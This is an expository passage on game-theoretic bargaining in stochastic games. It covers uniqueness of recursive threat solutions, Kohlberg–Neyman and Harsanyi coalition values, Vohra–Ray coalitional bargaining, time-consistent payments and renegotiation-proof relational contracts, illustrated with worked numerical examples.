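With transferable utility, the joint payoff V(s) and player 1's lead D(s) determine the bargain in each state. The earlier argument for δ = 0.8 that Shapley's equation has only one solution for D relies on a fact about ordinary zero-sum games. If no payoff in such a game changes by more than c, the minmax value changes by at most c. This is because player 1 can still secure at least the old value minus c by keeping their old optimal strategy, and player 2 can likewise hold player 1 to at most the old value plus c.

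Let G be the largest gap in any state between two guesses for D. The payoffs these guesses give in the equation's zero-sum games differ by at most δG, and so do the values of those games. If both guesses solve the equation, they equal those values, so G is at most δG. Because δ is below 1, G must be zero and the two solutions are the same.

A solution also exists, because when the calculation is repeated from any guess, each round changes the leads by at most δ times as much as the round before. The same proof works for V, with a maximum in place of a minmax value.

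The proof holds for any finite number of states and any rule for moving between them, so every two-player game with payments, finitely many actions and a common discount factor below 1 has exactly one set of recursive bargains. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (Chen, Richley and colleagues, 2023) proves this result and shows that the bargains equal those from threats that cover the whole game. With more than two players, it proves uniqueness only for some games.

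### Several threats, one division

In the arming game, player 1 can give up a payoff of 1 to reach a state where its lead is 2. Threatening to arm gives it a lead of 3δ − 1, which is zero when δ = 1/3. Threatening to wait also gives a lead of zero. At this δ, player 1 can threaten either action or any mixture of them, and the players still divide the joint payoff of 2 equally.

If talks failed, arming would leave each player with an expected payoff of 0, and waiting would leave each with 1/3. The theory determines the terms of the agreement in this case, but not how much the players would lose if talks broke down.

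As in Nash's static theory, the threats are interchangeable, so the players don't need to coordinate on which ones to use. Each player can pick any optimal threat for each state separately.

### Expectations that confirm themselves

A grant abstract from the National Science Foundation describes a stochastic game as "a family of interlocking Nash bargaining problems". With payments, these problems affect one another only through the leads, and a lead of 1 means the same in every state. Without payments, the rate at which the players can exchange payoff may differ between states and between points on one state's frontier. The contraction proof then fails, and there can be more than one solution.

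The following game is a constructed example with δ = 0.8. Player 1 chooses the row and player 2 the column.

| State A | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 0 | −10, −10 |
| Bottom | −10, −10 | 0, 1 |

| State B | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0 | −10, −10 |
| Bottom | −10, −10 | 0, 3 |

The game stays in its current state if the players choose top and left or bottom and right. Otherwise, each loses 10 and the game moves to the other state. Because the players would lose too much by moving to the other state first, an efficient agreement in A is a weighted average of (3, 0) and (0, 1), and one in B is a weighted average of (1, 0) and (0, 3).

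In both states, player 1 threatens top and player 2 threatens right. A breakdown therefore lowers each player's payoff by 2 after weighting by 1 − δ, and the players next bargain in the other state.

Suppose the players expect to agree on (1, 0) in B. The disagreement point in A is then (−2, −2) + 0.8 × (1, 0) = (−1.2, −2), and the product of gains is largest at (3, 0). If they expect (3, 0) in A, the disagreement point in B is (0.4, −2), and the product is largest at (1, 0). The two expectations are therefore consistent, and player 1 gets everything in both states.

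But the game is symmetric, so the players could just as well expect player 2 to get everything, with bargains of (0, 1) in A and (0, 3) in B. A third solution lies between these two, at about (1.67, 0.44) in A and (0.44, 1.67) in B. All three satisfy the full recursive definition, including the condition that neither player gains by changing threats. If the players could pay each other, the only solution would be 1.5 each in both states.

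The difference is due to the exchange rates. Player 1 loses three units for each extra unit player 2 gains in A, but only a third of a unit in B.

If the players start from the middle solution and come to expect 0.03 more for player 1 and 0.09 less for player 2 in B, the disagreement point in A changes by 0.024 for player 1 and −0.072 for player 2. Player 2's payoff counts three times as much in A, so player 1's weighted lead rises by 0.024 + 3 × 0.072 = 0.24. Player 1's payoff in A rises by half of that, 0.12.

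The new bargain in A changes the disagreement point in B, and the same calculation there raises player 1's payoff in B by about 0.053, almost double the initial change of 0.03. The change keeps growing each round until player 1 gets everything. With payments, a change of 0.03 for each player would shrink to 0.019 after one round and soon approach zero.

When the frontiers are straight lines, as they are here, a change that passes through both states returns multiplied by

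δ²(1 + k)²/(4k),

where k is the ratio between the two exchange rates. In the example, k = 3 ÷ (1/3) = 9 and the factor is about 1.78. If the exchange rates were equal, k would be 1 and the factor would be δ², as it is with payments. At δ = 0.8, changes grow only if the exchange rates differ by more than a factor of four.

### What a condition for uniqueness has to control

Abreu and Pearce claim that certain conditions on the structure of a stochastic game guarantee a unique division. Any such condition has to rule out the kind of feedback in this example. Two simple restrictions do so, though they may not be the ones Abreu and Pearce use.

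One case is a common exchange rate, where the efficient frontier in every state is a straight line with the same slope. The payoffs can then be rescaled so that the players exchange them one for one, and the contraction proof works even without payments. Without payments, a bargain may stop at the end of a frontier, but this can only reduce the gap between two guesses.

The other restriction is that a disagreement never brings the game back to a state it has left. The arming game has this property, since player 1 never gives up the weapons. One can then solve the last states first and work backwards. If the game can stay in a state for several periods, the bargain there still depends on the bargain the players expect in that state next period. This dependence shrinks both players' gains from agreement by the same factor, so it doesn't create a second solution.

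A sharply curved frontier also helps make the solution unique. If player 1 could gain slightly only if player 2 lost much more, and vice versa, the bargain would hardly move when the disagreement point changed. Many real agreements may have this feature, for example when one technical plan is much better for both sides than any alternative.

Patience has no simple effect on uniqueness. In the example, δ = 0.5 leaves only one solution, (3, 0) in A and (0, 3) in B, because the next bargain matters less. The solution is also unique at δ = 0.99, because moving between the states barely lowers payoffs over the whole game. The players can therefore reach almost the same payoffs from either state, and the exchange rates are nearly equal.

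Some uniqueness proofs don't need a contraction. *Uniqueness of stationary equilibrium payoffs in coalitional bargaining* (2010) uses the fixed-point index, which in ordinary cases gives each solution a sign of +1 or −1, and the signs add up to +1. Showing that every solution has a positive sign therefore proves that there is only one. In the example, the two extreme solutions have positive signs and the middle one has a negative sign, so a proof by this method would also need a restriction that excludes solutions like the middle one.

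### Why threats for the whole game give one answer

Kohlberg and Neyman get a unique solution for every two-player game because players in their model never bargain again after a breakdown. In the example, the threats of top and right leave both players with −10 in every period. The product of gains over (−10, −10) is largest at (3, 0) if the game starts in A and at (0, 3) if it starts in B.

Nash's static argument then rules out a second solution. If two solutions gave player 1 different payoffs, player 1 could guarantee the higher payoff by using the threat from the better one, while player 2 could hold player 1 to the lower payoff by using the threat from the other, which is impossible.

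The argument works because a pair of whole-game threats always leads to the same disagreement point. In the recursion, the disagreement point also depends on what the players expect to agree on later. Threatening top in A secures 3 for player 1 if both players expect (1, 0) in B. If they expect (0, 3) instead, player 2 can hold player 1 to zero by threatening right. These statements are consistent, so both solutions remain possible.

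Kohlberg and Neyman's uniqueness result therefore depends on the strong assumption that no further talks follow a breakdown. If two governments will in fact meet again next year, their beliefs about next year's agreement may affect this year's terms, and more than one set of beliefs may be consistent. Ruling out further talks gives a definite answer but doesn't show which of these beliefs the governments would hold.

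### Players who don't discount the future

At δ = 1, the contraction proof fails even with payments, because the gap between two guesses no longer has to shrink. Current payoffs also drop out of Shapley's equation, because their weight, 1 − δ, is zero.

In the Big Match, every D from zero upward now solves the equation, although the value of the game is ½. If player 1 continues, the equation gives a lead of D whatever player 2 does. If player 1 stops, the lead is 1 against left and 0 against right. So when D is zero or more, player 1 can secure D by continuing, and player 2 can hold player 1 to D by choosing right.

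Mertens and Neyman's value, which each player can nearly secure at every low enough discount rate, avoids this problem. If there were two such values, then at low enough discount rates player 1 could secure almost the higher one while player 2 could hold player 1 to almost the lower one, which is impossible. Proving that a value always exists was the hard part.

Given this value, Kohlberg and Neyman's uniqueness theorem also covers undiscounted two-player games, with or without payments. They acknowledge that a solution here may seem surprising, because nobody has a general existence theorem for even approximate Nash equilibria in undiscounted games with many players. Their solution uses only the values of zero-sum contests, so it doesn't depend on such a theorem.

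The agreement is easier to handle than the threats. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that a single planner always has a stationary plan that is optimal for every sufficiently low discount rate. Two players who cooperate can therefore follow one stationary plan without knowing the exact discount rate, provided it is low enough. In the Big Match, by contrast, player 1 has no stationary threat that works well for all low discount rates.

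Kohlberg and Neyman also show how discounted solutions approach the undiscounted one. Let r = 1 − δ be the discount rate. A solution must satisfy finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. By a general theorem about such systems, there are solutions with payoffs that can be written, for small r, as a convergent series in r or in a root of r, such as √r. Payoffs of this form can't keep oscillating as r falls. In two-player games, each discount rate has only one solution, so the division converges to a single limit. Convergence may be slow. If the distance to the limit shrinks in proportion to √r, reducing the discount rate from 1% to 0.01% brings the division only ten times closer.

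### A surplus that changes on its own

*A Stochastic Model of Sequential Bargaining with Complete Information* (Merlo and Wilson, 1995) studies bargaining over a surplus whose size can change over time, as can the order in which players move. Both follow a Markov process, meaning that the probabilities for the next period depend only on the current state. In each period, one player proposes a division, which takes effect only if everyone accepts it. The players can't influence the state or hurt one another during a disagreement, so their only threat is to refuse.

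Merlo and Tang (2009), in *Identification of Stochastic Sequential Bargaining Models*, describe the solution when players value the surplus at a constant rate and share a discount factor. If c(s) is the size of the surplus in state s, the players' total payoff satisfies

w(s) = max{c(s), δE[w(s′)]}.

They agree when c(s) is at least δE[w(s′)] and otherwise wait. The contraction argument for the planner's equation for V also applies to this equation, so the total is unique.

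The proposer offers the other players exactly what they would expect from waiting and keeps any gain from agreeing. Each player's payoff is δ times what that player expects next period, plus the gain c(s) − δE[w(s′)] if the player is the proposer and the gain is positive. Once the total payoff w is known, each player's equation contains only that player's own payoff, so the contraction argument applies again.

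Suppose the surplus is 6 today and 10 from tomorrow onward, δ = 0.9, and a coin toss selects one of two proposers each period. Waiting is worth 9 in total, which is more than 6, so the players don't agree today and being today's proposer brings no advantage. Tomorrow, each player expects 5 before the toss. After it, the proposer gets 5.5 and the other player gets 4.5.

The delay in this example isn't wasteful, unlike the delays that Busch and Wen found in games with several equilibria. Merlo and Tang note that researchers have used the model to study coalition governments, corporate bankruptcies and sovereign debt. A unique equilibrium helps such work because it gives one prediction to compare with the data.

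Uniqueness again depends on a common exchange rate. When Merlo and Tang allow concave utility or different discount factors, they assume that players use strategies with the same expected equilibrium payoffs in every negotiation in their data. They wouldn't need this assumption if the theory still guaranteed a single equilibrium payoff for each player.

### What stationarity contributes

With two players, Merlo and Wilson's model has a single subgame-perfect equilibrium, even if strategies can depend on the full history, so its stationarity is a result of the theory. With more players, Merlo and Tang report uniqueness only among equilibria that are assumed to be stationary.

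In a negotiation game with threats, stationarity alone doesn't select the threat solution, even with two players. In state B of the arming game, the players can share 2 per period, and the threat solution gives all of it to player 1. Suppose that neither can earn more than 0 in a period of disagreement, and that both always demand 1, whatever the threats. A player who asked for more would get at most 0 this period and 1 in each later period, so neither has a reason to deviate. This equilibrium is stationary, but the threats have no effect on the division. Something else, such as Nash's smoothing argument or the presence of behavioural types, has to connect the demands to the threats.

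If the players apply the Nash bargaining solution in every period and can make payments, they reach the same bargains whether or not their expectations depend on past play. The argument is the same as for repeated games, with Shapley's equation in place of a single difference game. Applying the equation repeatedly to any finite upper and lower bounds on player 1's lead in each state makes both converge to D(s).

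This proof doesn't apply without payments, and in the example with states A and B past play can matter. Suppose the players expect player 1 to get everything in all later bargains if their first breakdown moves the game to the other state, and player 2 to get everything if the game stays where it is. Either expectation is self-fulfilling from then on. Requiring stationarity would rule out this arrangement but still leave three solutions.

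Stationarity would have a much larger effect if the players had no contracts. *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Horner, Sugaya and colleagues, 2010) gives conditions under which sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above their minmax payoffs. Such equilibria generally rely on rewards and punishments for past play. Stationary strategies exclude these, which can rule out cooperation. In the repeated game from the background section, where two players can cooperate or defect, the only stationary equilibrium is for both to defect in every period. The recursive solution avoids this problem because a binding contract, rather than the fear of punishment, keeps the players to their agreement.

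## More than two players

When talks between two players break down, each faces the other. With three players, one might face the other two, or join one of them against the third. The number of ways to split into two opposing sides rises from 3 with three players to 511 with ten. Extending Nash's theory requires working out what each coalition, or group of players who act together, would threaten to do to everyone else, and deciding how much each possible conflict should affect the final division.

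Myerson (1978), in *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games*, combines the choice of threats and the settlement in a single game. Every coalition, or set of players, picks a joint threat, and a settlement function turns all these threats into a payoff for each player. The threats are in equilibrium if no coalition would gain by changing its own. This definition works with any settlement function, but when utility is transferable, only one function satisfies Myerson's two proposed axioms. Its payoffs are efficient and closely related to the Shapley value, a well-known rule for dividing a joint gain among many players.

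### The Shapley value

Shapley's 1953 rule starts with a number v(S) for each coalition S, the total its members can get on their own. If the players arrive one at a time, each player's marginal contribution is the amount their arrival adds to the total. The rule gives each player their Shapley value, which is the average of their marginal contributions over all possible orders of arrival.

Suppose that a project would give three neighbours 1 each, but only player 1 can approve it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern defined a coalition's worth as the total it can guarantee whatever the others do. Player 1 can guarantee 1 alone, 2 with one other player and 3 with both. The other two can guarantee nothing without player 1. If the players join in random order, player 1 adds 1 when joining first, 2 when second and 3 when last, for an average of 2. The other two average 0.5 each.

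These numbers overstate player 1's power because, like the older rule for two players, they leave out player 1's own loss of 1 from refusing approval. Kohlberg and Neyman recount that Shapley saw this problem: a coalition's guarantees don't reflect whether a threat hurts only its target or also the people who make it.

The problem does not arise in a pure-exchange economy, where people can only trade what they own. Outsiders can't affect what a coalition's members get by trading among themselves, so nobody can make a costly threat.

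### A formula for threats by coalitions

In 1963, John Harsanyi modified Shapley's rule to use Nash's idea of comparing the damage to both sides. For each coalition S, let d_S be the minmax value of the zero-sum game in which S and everyone else each act as a single player, and the payoff is the total for S minus the total for everyone else. For the coalition of all players, d_S is the largest joint payoff.

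Harsanyi's procedure was complicated, but Kohlberg and Neyman reduced it to a short formula. With n players, player i receives

(d_{i,1} + d_{i,2} + … + d_{i,n})/n,

where d_{i,k} is the average of d_S over all coalitions of k players that include player i. With two players, this is the (s + d)/2 formula.

In the project example, player 1 alone controls the outcome, so the zero-sum games are easy to solve:

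| Sides | Lead if player 1 approves | Lead if player 1 refuses | d_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 against players 2 and 3 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Players 1 and 2 against player 3 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Players 1 and 3 against player 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All three together | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The averages of d_S over player 1's coalitions of one, two and three players are 0, 1 and 3, so player 1 gets 4/3, or about 1.33. For player 2, d_S is −1 alone, 1 in the coalition with player 1, 0 in the coalition with player 3 and 3 in the coalition of all three. The averages by coalition size are −1, 0.5 and 3, so player 2 gets 5/6, or about 0.83. Player 3 gets the same amount.

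If the project affected only player 1 and one neighbour, refusing it would hurt both equally and player 1 would gain nothing from the threat. With two neighbours, the threat hurts them, combined, twice as much as it hurts player 1. If refusing hurt player 1 by an extra 0.6, player 1's payoff would fall by 0.2, to about 1.13.

As the number of people who need an official's approval grows, the official's share of the total gain approaches a quarter. Kohlberg and Neyman also consider an official who risks punishment for refusing without good reason. If the expected punishment is half of what the others would lose, the official's share falls to a sixteenth. If two officials must both approve, they get about 42% between them, but if approval from either is enough, they get about 8%.

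Competition on the other side has the opposite effect. An official with one permit worth 10 gets 5 from a single builder, about 6.67 if two identical builders compete for it, and 9 if nine do.

Under this formula, all members of a coalition want the same threat, because d_S has the same positive weight in each member's payoff. In a three-player game, for example, raising d_S for players 1 and 2 by 0.6 increases each of their payoffs by 0.1 and reduces player 3's by 0.2. The choice of threats therefore separates into zero-sum games, one for each way of splitting the players.

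The formula is also a Shapley value. Each coalition S has a worth v(S), chosen so that v(S) minus the worth of everyone else equals d_S. Many choices of v meet this condition, but they all have the same Shapley value, which can be shown by pairing each order of arrival with its reverse. If player i joins a coalition P in one order, then i joins all the other players outside P in the reverse order. The two marginal contributions add up to d_S for P together with i, plus d_S for everyone outside P. Both coalitions contain i, so averaging over all orders gives an average of d_S over the coalitions that include i.

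Shapley's original theorem doesn't apply directly to the numbers d_S, because it requires the empty coalition to be worth zero, and here the empty coalition's number is minus the largest joint payoff. *Games of Threats* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2018) shows that versions of Shapley's axioms still select a unique value, which is again an average of d_S. Their 2021 paper derives the formula from their five axioms for games in which players choose actions. The balanced threats axiom now requires that if d_S is zero for every coalition, including the coalition of all players, then everyone gets zero.

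### Coalitions in stochastic games

The extension to stochastic games replaces each d_S with the value of a zero-sum stochastic game between S and everyone else. As with two players, this value exists and is unique with or without discounting. The division is therefore unique too, as long as players can make payments.

Without payments, Kohlberg and Neyman again look for weights at which the players can reach the formula's result by coordinating their actions. To show that such weights exist, they start from any set of weights and compare the weighted payoff the formula gives each player with what the player would get from a joint plan that maximises the weighted total. They raise a player's weight if the formula gives that player more than the plan does, and lower it if the formula gives less. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of weights needs no adjustment. The proof covers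 stochastic games with or without discounting, so a solution always exists.

With three or more players who can't pay each other, there may be several solutions. Nash's uniqueness argument for two players relies on one doing better only if the other does worse. With three players, a different solution might favour players 1 and 2 at the expense of player 3. It may also use different weights, which change what each coalition tries to achieve with its threats. Kohlberg and Neyman point out that exchange economies can likewise have several equilibria when utility isn't transferable.

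Kohlberg and Neyman rule out bargaining again after a breakdown. Allowing it doesn't change the division between two players who can make payments, but it can change the division among three, as a constructed example shows. Suppose the neighbours' project takes a year to build, only player 1 can start construction, and nobody earns anything until it is finished. Once it is built, each player earns 1 in every year that player 1 lets it run. With δ = 0.8 and permanent threats, each player gets 0.8 times their payoff in the original example, so player 1 gets about 1.07 and the others get about 0.67 each.

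Now suppose a breakdown lasts only one year, after which all three players bargain again. If player 1 faces the other two and starts construction, next year's bargain will give player 1 about 1.33 and the others 1.67 between them, so player 1 will be behind by 0.33. If player 1 threatens to delay construction instead, player 1 would be behind by only about 0.19 in next year's bargain. The consistent solution gives player 1 about 1.10 and the others 0.65 each.

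With two players there is only one possible conflict, so player 1's lead in the agreed payoffs always equals the lead in that conflict. With three, the agreed payoffs average over several possible conflicts, so a coalition's lead in next year's agreement usually differs from the lead it would have if the two sides stayed in conflict. Kohlberg and Neyman's uniqueness theorem therefore doesn't automatically cover larger groups that can return to bargaining.

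### Whether the others would stay united

A more basic objection is that d_S assumes everyone outside S acts as one player whose only aim is to reduce the lead of S. Opponents may not cooperate so closely, and some of the alliances this would require are odd.

In one of Kohlberg and Neyman's examples, players 1 and 2 can coordinate on an outcome that gives all three players a payoff of 2, or on one that gives all three a payoff of 1. If they fail to coordinate, everyone gets 0. Player 3 makes no choice. The formula gives players 1 and 2 about 2.22 each and player 3 about 1.56. Calculating d_S for player 1 alone requires assuming that player 2 sides with player 3 and tries to prevent coordination, although this hurts player 2 exactly as much as player 1. Kohlberg and Neyman interpret player 3's payments as incentives for the other two not to use their threats.

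One way to test such assumptions is to ask which negotiations would produce the result. In *Bargaining and Cooperation in Strategic Form Games*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2010) add a bargaining procedure with several stages to a game in which players choose actions. They call it the proposer-commitment procedure and base it on Nash's two-player theory. When utility is transferable, they find a link between this procedure and the Shapley value.

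Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Bargaining and Value*, also derive the Shapley value from noncooperative bargaining in a model that fixes in advance what each coalition can achieve. The proposer-commitment procedure is closer to the problem of threats because it lets what a coalition can achieve depend on other players' actions. But like Nash's theory, it assumes that players can commit to their threats.

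### Threats that solve smaller bargaining problems

In *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, Vohra and Ray (2025) assume that each coalition responds to the others in its own interest, rather than that outsiders unite to harm a coalition that leaves. To threaten to leave, a coalition's members must also bargain among themselves and agree on how to share what they would get.

The calculation starts with all players acting alone in an ordinary Nash equilibrium. It then moves to pairs, each of which has to give its members enough that neither would rather be alone. These results determine what a pair could expect if it left a group of three, and so on up to the coalition of all players. At each step, the members maximise the product of their gains over their individual disagreement payoffs, but only among divisions that no smaller group would leave.

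Vohra and Ray's recursion therefore runs over coalitions, not states. It has a definite starting point and ends after finitely many steps, whereas a stochastic game can keep returning to earlier states.

Suppose three identical firms could earn 36 in total as a cartel. If one left and the other two stayed together, the firm that left would earn 16 and the pair would earn 8 each. If all three competed separately, each would earn 9, so the remaining pair would split up. A firm that leaves can therefore expect only 9, so all three stay in the cartel and earn 12 each.

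The remaining firms behave differently in another of Vohra and Ray's examples, where the firms' unit costs are 1, 3 and 5 and the price is 23 minus total output. If any one firm left, the other two would stay together. By leaving alone, the firms could earn 64, 36 and about 21.8 respectively. These amounts add up to about 121.8, but the full cartel can earn only 121, so it can't keep all three firms. Two of them form a smaller cartel while the third stays outside, and the three firms' total profit falls to 100 or less.

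Kohlberg and Neyman's solution keeps the full cartel together. All firms share equally the profit that the least efficient firm could earn as a monopolist. The others then share equally the extra profit that the next least efficient firm could earn, and so on. In this case the firms get 57.5, 36.5 and 27.

The lowest-cost firm accepts 57.5 instead of leaving for 64 because the formula assumes that the others would retaliate. Its threat power is calculated as if it produced 11 units and the other two firms together produced 10. The price then falls to 2, so the lowest-cost firm earns 11 and the others lose 10. If the others were not committed to selling at a loss, they would cut production to 6 units and earn 36, and the lowest-cost firm would earn 64.

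Commitment matters in the same way in Vohra and Ray's environmental example. Three identical countries benefit from one another's efforts to reduce pollution, and an agreement among all three can give each a payoff of about 3.46. A country that leaves gets about 3.50, because the other two still cooperate and it benefits from their efforts while doing less itself. If the other two could commit to ending all cooperation, the country that left would get only 2.67 and would prefer to stay. But ending cooperation would also reduce their own payoffs from 2.89 to 2.67, so they would not carry out the threat. Vohra and Ray therefore predict an agreement between only two countries, although the three could get a higher total payoff by all cooperating.

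The two solutions also differ in how threats affect the division once a group agrees. Kohlberg and Neyman's formula includes every coalition's threat power in the average, whereas in Vohra and Ray's solution a coalition's threat is a constraint that affects the division only if the coalition would otherwise leave.

Suppose that three players can share 1, that players 1 and 2 could get 0.6 without player 3, and that no other pair or single player can get anything. The Shapley value gives about 0.43 to each of players 1 and 2 and 0.13 to player 3. In Vohra and Ray's solution with equal bargaining weights, each player gets a third. Players 1 and 2 would get only 0.3 each if they left, so their threat to leave has no effect.

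If players 1 and 2 could get 0.8 without player 3, they would get 0.4 each by leaving, so an equal three-way division would no longer stop them from leaving. Vohra and Ray's solution then gives 0.4 to one of them and 0.3 to each of the other two. The player who gets 0.4 has no reason to leave, and the other can't get the 0.8 without that player. Players 1 and 2 are in identical positions, and the theory doesn't determine which gets the larger share.

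When players can't commit to harming those who leave, this approach seems more realistic than assuming that the opposition always stays united. But in Vohra and Ray's games, a breakaway group can only divide further, and can't join players from outside the coalition it left. Their games also have no changing state, so a version for stochastic games would need a recursion over both coalitions and states.

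## Renegotiation and agreements that nobody enforces

In the recursive solution, players carry out a threat for one period and then bargain again, so the solution already allows them to renegotiate threats. With payments, the division is the same whether threats last one period, forever, or any number of periods in between. A longer commitment only increases what players lose if bargaining breaks down.

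So far we have assumed that the agreement is a binding contract covering all later play. This is a strong assumption because a new government may repudiate a treaty, a court may be unable to check whether someone did the promised work, and no court has authority over many disputes.

### Contracts that last one period

Suppose a court enforces contracts only for the current period. The players then have to bargain again every period, even if they agreed in the last one. If they can make payments in every period, having to bargain again doesn't affect what they get.

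Let a be the pair of actions that the best joint plan prescribes in state s, and let t = (t₁, t₂) be the payments the players receive this period. Each player should get the bargained payoff v(s), given that the next bargain will be v(s′):

v(s) = (1 − δ)(g(s, a) + t) + δE[v(s′)].

This equation determines t. The payments must also sum to zero, since nobody outside the game contributes. The two bargained payoffs add up to V(s), which equals (1 − δ)(g₁ + g₂) + δE[V(s′)] under the best plan, so adding the two players' equations gives t₁ + t₂ = 0. No other one-period contract can produce a larger total, so the players bargain over the same total from the same disagreement point as before and reach the same division.

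In the lake dispute, suppose only the upstream country can pollute the lake and δ = 0.8. Each country earns 1.5 in a clean year. Dumping doesn't change that year's incomes, but the lake is dirty from the next year on. In a dirty year, the upstream country earns 1 and the downstream country earns nothing. Cleaning the lake takes a year of work by both countries, during which neither earns anything.

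The upstream country threatens to dump. Its lead is 1 when the lake is dirty and 0.8 when it is clean, so the bargains are (1.7, 0.7) and (1.9, 1.1). If the lake is dirty, the one-period contract requires both countries to clean it and the downstream country to pay 0.9. In each later year, the downstream country pays 0.4 to keep the lake clean. The upstream country gets 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1.9 = 1.7, which equals its payoff in the dirty-lake bargain.

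The timing of the payments matters. Without the first payment, the upstream country would need 2.125 in every later year to average 1.7. But once the lake was clean, the downstream country would bargain again and concede only 1.9.

Suppose that neither country can pay anything in the cleaning year, because the work uses up both budgets. A long binding contract could still promise the upstream country 2.125 a year afterwards. With one-period contracts, the upstream country loses its lead over the other. If the lake is dirty, agreeing to clean it would bring the upstream country only 0.8 of its lead in a clean lake, and if the lake is clean, threatening to dump would bring it only 0.8 of its lead in a dirty one, so both leads must be zero. The countries get 1.2 each if the lake is dirty and 1.5 each if it is clean. The upstream country still prefers to clean the lake, because another dirty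 year would leave it with 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 1.16.

When players can't pay each other and no joint action produces the right shares in some period, one-period contracts offer fewer divisions than a long contract. The players may then settle on a different bargain or give up part of the joint payoff. A long contract avoids this if changing it requires both players' consent. The contract is already efficient, so any change that helped one player would hurt the other, who would refuse.

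Balancing payments like those in the lake dispute make an agreement subgame consistent, or time-consistent. Leon Petrosjan (also spelled Petrosyan) worked on this kind of stability from the 1970s. Parilina and Tampieri (2018), in *Stability and cooperative solution in stochastic games*, give the payments in matrix form as

βᵢ = (I − δΠ)σᵢ.

Here σᵢ lists the total that player i should receive from each state onward, Π contains the probabilities of moving between states under the joint plan, I is the identity matrix, and βᵢ is player i's income in each state after payments. This is the equation for t with discounted totals in place of averages. The equation works for any rule that divides the joint payoff in every state, including the Shapley value, so time consistency is no reason to prefer the threat solution to another such rule.

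### Agreements without a court

*Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* (Watson, 2021) distinguishes external enforcement, by courts and other third parties, from self-enforcement, in which the parties keep an agreement because it is in their own interest. Almost all contracts combine the two.

In one of Watson's examples, how much a worker and a firm gain depends on what a court can see. The worker chooses one of three projects. The best costs the worker 11 and earns the firm 19, a gain of 8. The other two, one cheap and one expensive, each bring a gain of 6. The court sees only a signal of the choice, which is good with probability 1/2 for the best project, 1/4 for the cheap one and 1 for the expensive one. The worker prefers the best project to the cheap one only if the bonus for a good signal is at least 40, and to the expensive one only if the bonus is at most 22.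 If they work together only once, no bonus can make the worker prefer the best project to both others, so they gain at most 6.

Without a court, players must have their own reasons to act and pay as agreed. Parilina and Tampieri give a condition for this. In every state, each player must expect at least as much from the agreement as from deviating in the best way for one period and then receiving the lowest payoffs the others can force on that player.

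The lake agreement meets this condition. If the downstream country refuses to pay in a clean year, it saves 0.4, but the upstream country can start dumping the next year, which would cut the downstream country's average payoff from 1.1 to 0.54. An agreement to clean the lake without any payments also meets the condition, even though it gives the upstream country no advantage, so self-enforcement alone doesn't select the threat solution here.

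Parilina and Tampieri's condition guarantees a Nash equilibrium, but not necessarily a subgame-perfect one. The upstream country may not want to carry out the punishment, since dumping permanently would eventually lower its income from 1.5 to 1 a year. Both countries would also gain by cancelling the punishment and returning to a clean lake.

### Punishments that both players would cancel

The repeated game from the background section has the same problem. Two players get 3 each while they cooperate, and a defection ends cooperation for good, which leaves each with 1. After a defection, both would gain by cooperating again, but if they expect to do so, the punishment no longer deters defection.

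In the late 1980s, several economists proposed definitions of renegotiation-proof equilibrium that exclude such punishments. Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads to a situation that both players consider worse than another situation in the same equilibrium. Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray independently proposed essentially the same condition.

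Cooperation can pass this test if the punishment benefits the victim. Suppose that after a defection, the offender cooperates for one period while the victim defects, and then both cooperate again. With δ = 0.9, the offender's average payoff from then on is 2.7 and the victim's is 3.2. Forgiving the offender at once would give the victim only 3, so the victim refuses. The punishment also deters defection, since a defector gets 5 for one period and then averages 2.7, for an overall average of 2.93, which is less than the 3 from continued cooperation.

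But permanent defection also passes this test, because it always leads to the same pair of payoffs. Farrell and Maskin therefore also define a strong version, in which no situation may be worse for both players than a situation in another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. Some games have no equilibrium that meets this standard.

David Pearce compares equilibria differently, because players who cancel a punishment today should expect to cancel similar ones later, which may make the new agreement unworkable. In his version, players abandon a punishment only for an equilibrium that never requires one as bad.

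Goldlücke and Kranz (2022), in *Reconciling Relational Contracting and Hold-up*, explain that definitions like Farrell and Maskin's treat the current agreement as the default, so if one player blocks a change, the agreement stands, including any punishment it prescribes. They add that Abreu, Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti criticised this criterion in 1993 because players might start renegotiating more easily than it assumes. Kirk (2025), in *Sustainable Exploitation Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure*, considers stochastic games in which the relationship can collapse irreversibly, and compares only stationary equilibria that avoid the collapse.

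Payments make renegotiation-proofness easier to achieve. An offender can pay a fine, and cooperation then resumes. A fine only moves money from one player to the other, so cancelling it can't benefit both. Goldlücke and Kranz conclude that renegotiation-proofness often rules out few payoffs when players can pay one another. In the repeated game, patient players could share the 6 equally or have player 2 pay player 1 one unit each period.

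Renegotiation-proofness can therefore preserve the joint payoff without determining how the players divide it. It also leaves no role for bargaining power, because a player who benefits from the current agreement can refuse to discuss it.

### Bargaining over what to do next

In *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining*, Miller and Watson (2013) let players bargain in every period over an agreement that nobody will enforce. Each period has a negotiation phase, in which the players can make payments, and then an action phase. In a contractual equilibrium, they choose the self-enforcing plan with the largest joint payoff and divide the gain over the disagreement point according to their fixed bargaining weights.

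If talks fail, the players make no payments, choose actions in their own interest given what they expect later, and negotiate again next period. Their actions during a disagreement can depend on how they behaved in earlier periods.

Miller and Watson (2023), in *An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts*, derive this from three axioms about a game in which a randomly chosen player makes an offer:

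- Internal agreement consistency: if the players agree to continue as they would have after some other history in the same equilibrium, they do so.
- No-fault disagreement: if talks fail, later play does not depend on who made the offer, what it was or whether anyone made a payment.
- Pareto external agreement consistency: if the players agree on payoffs from the best equilibria that meet the other two axioms, they carry out that agreement.

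For every discount factor, a contractual equilibrium exists, and all such equilibria give the same joint payoff. This payoff depends on the bargaining weights and can be below the best available. *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, an earlier draft by Miller and Watson, includes a simple example of a worker and a firm.

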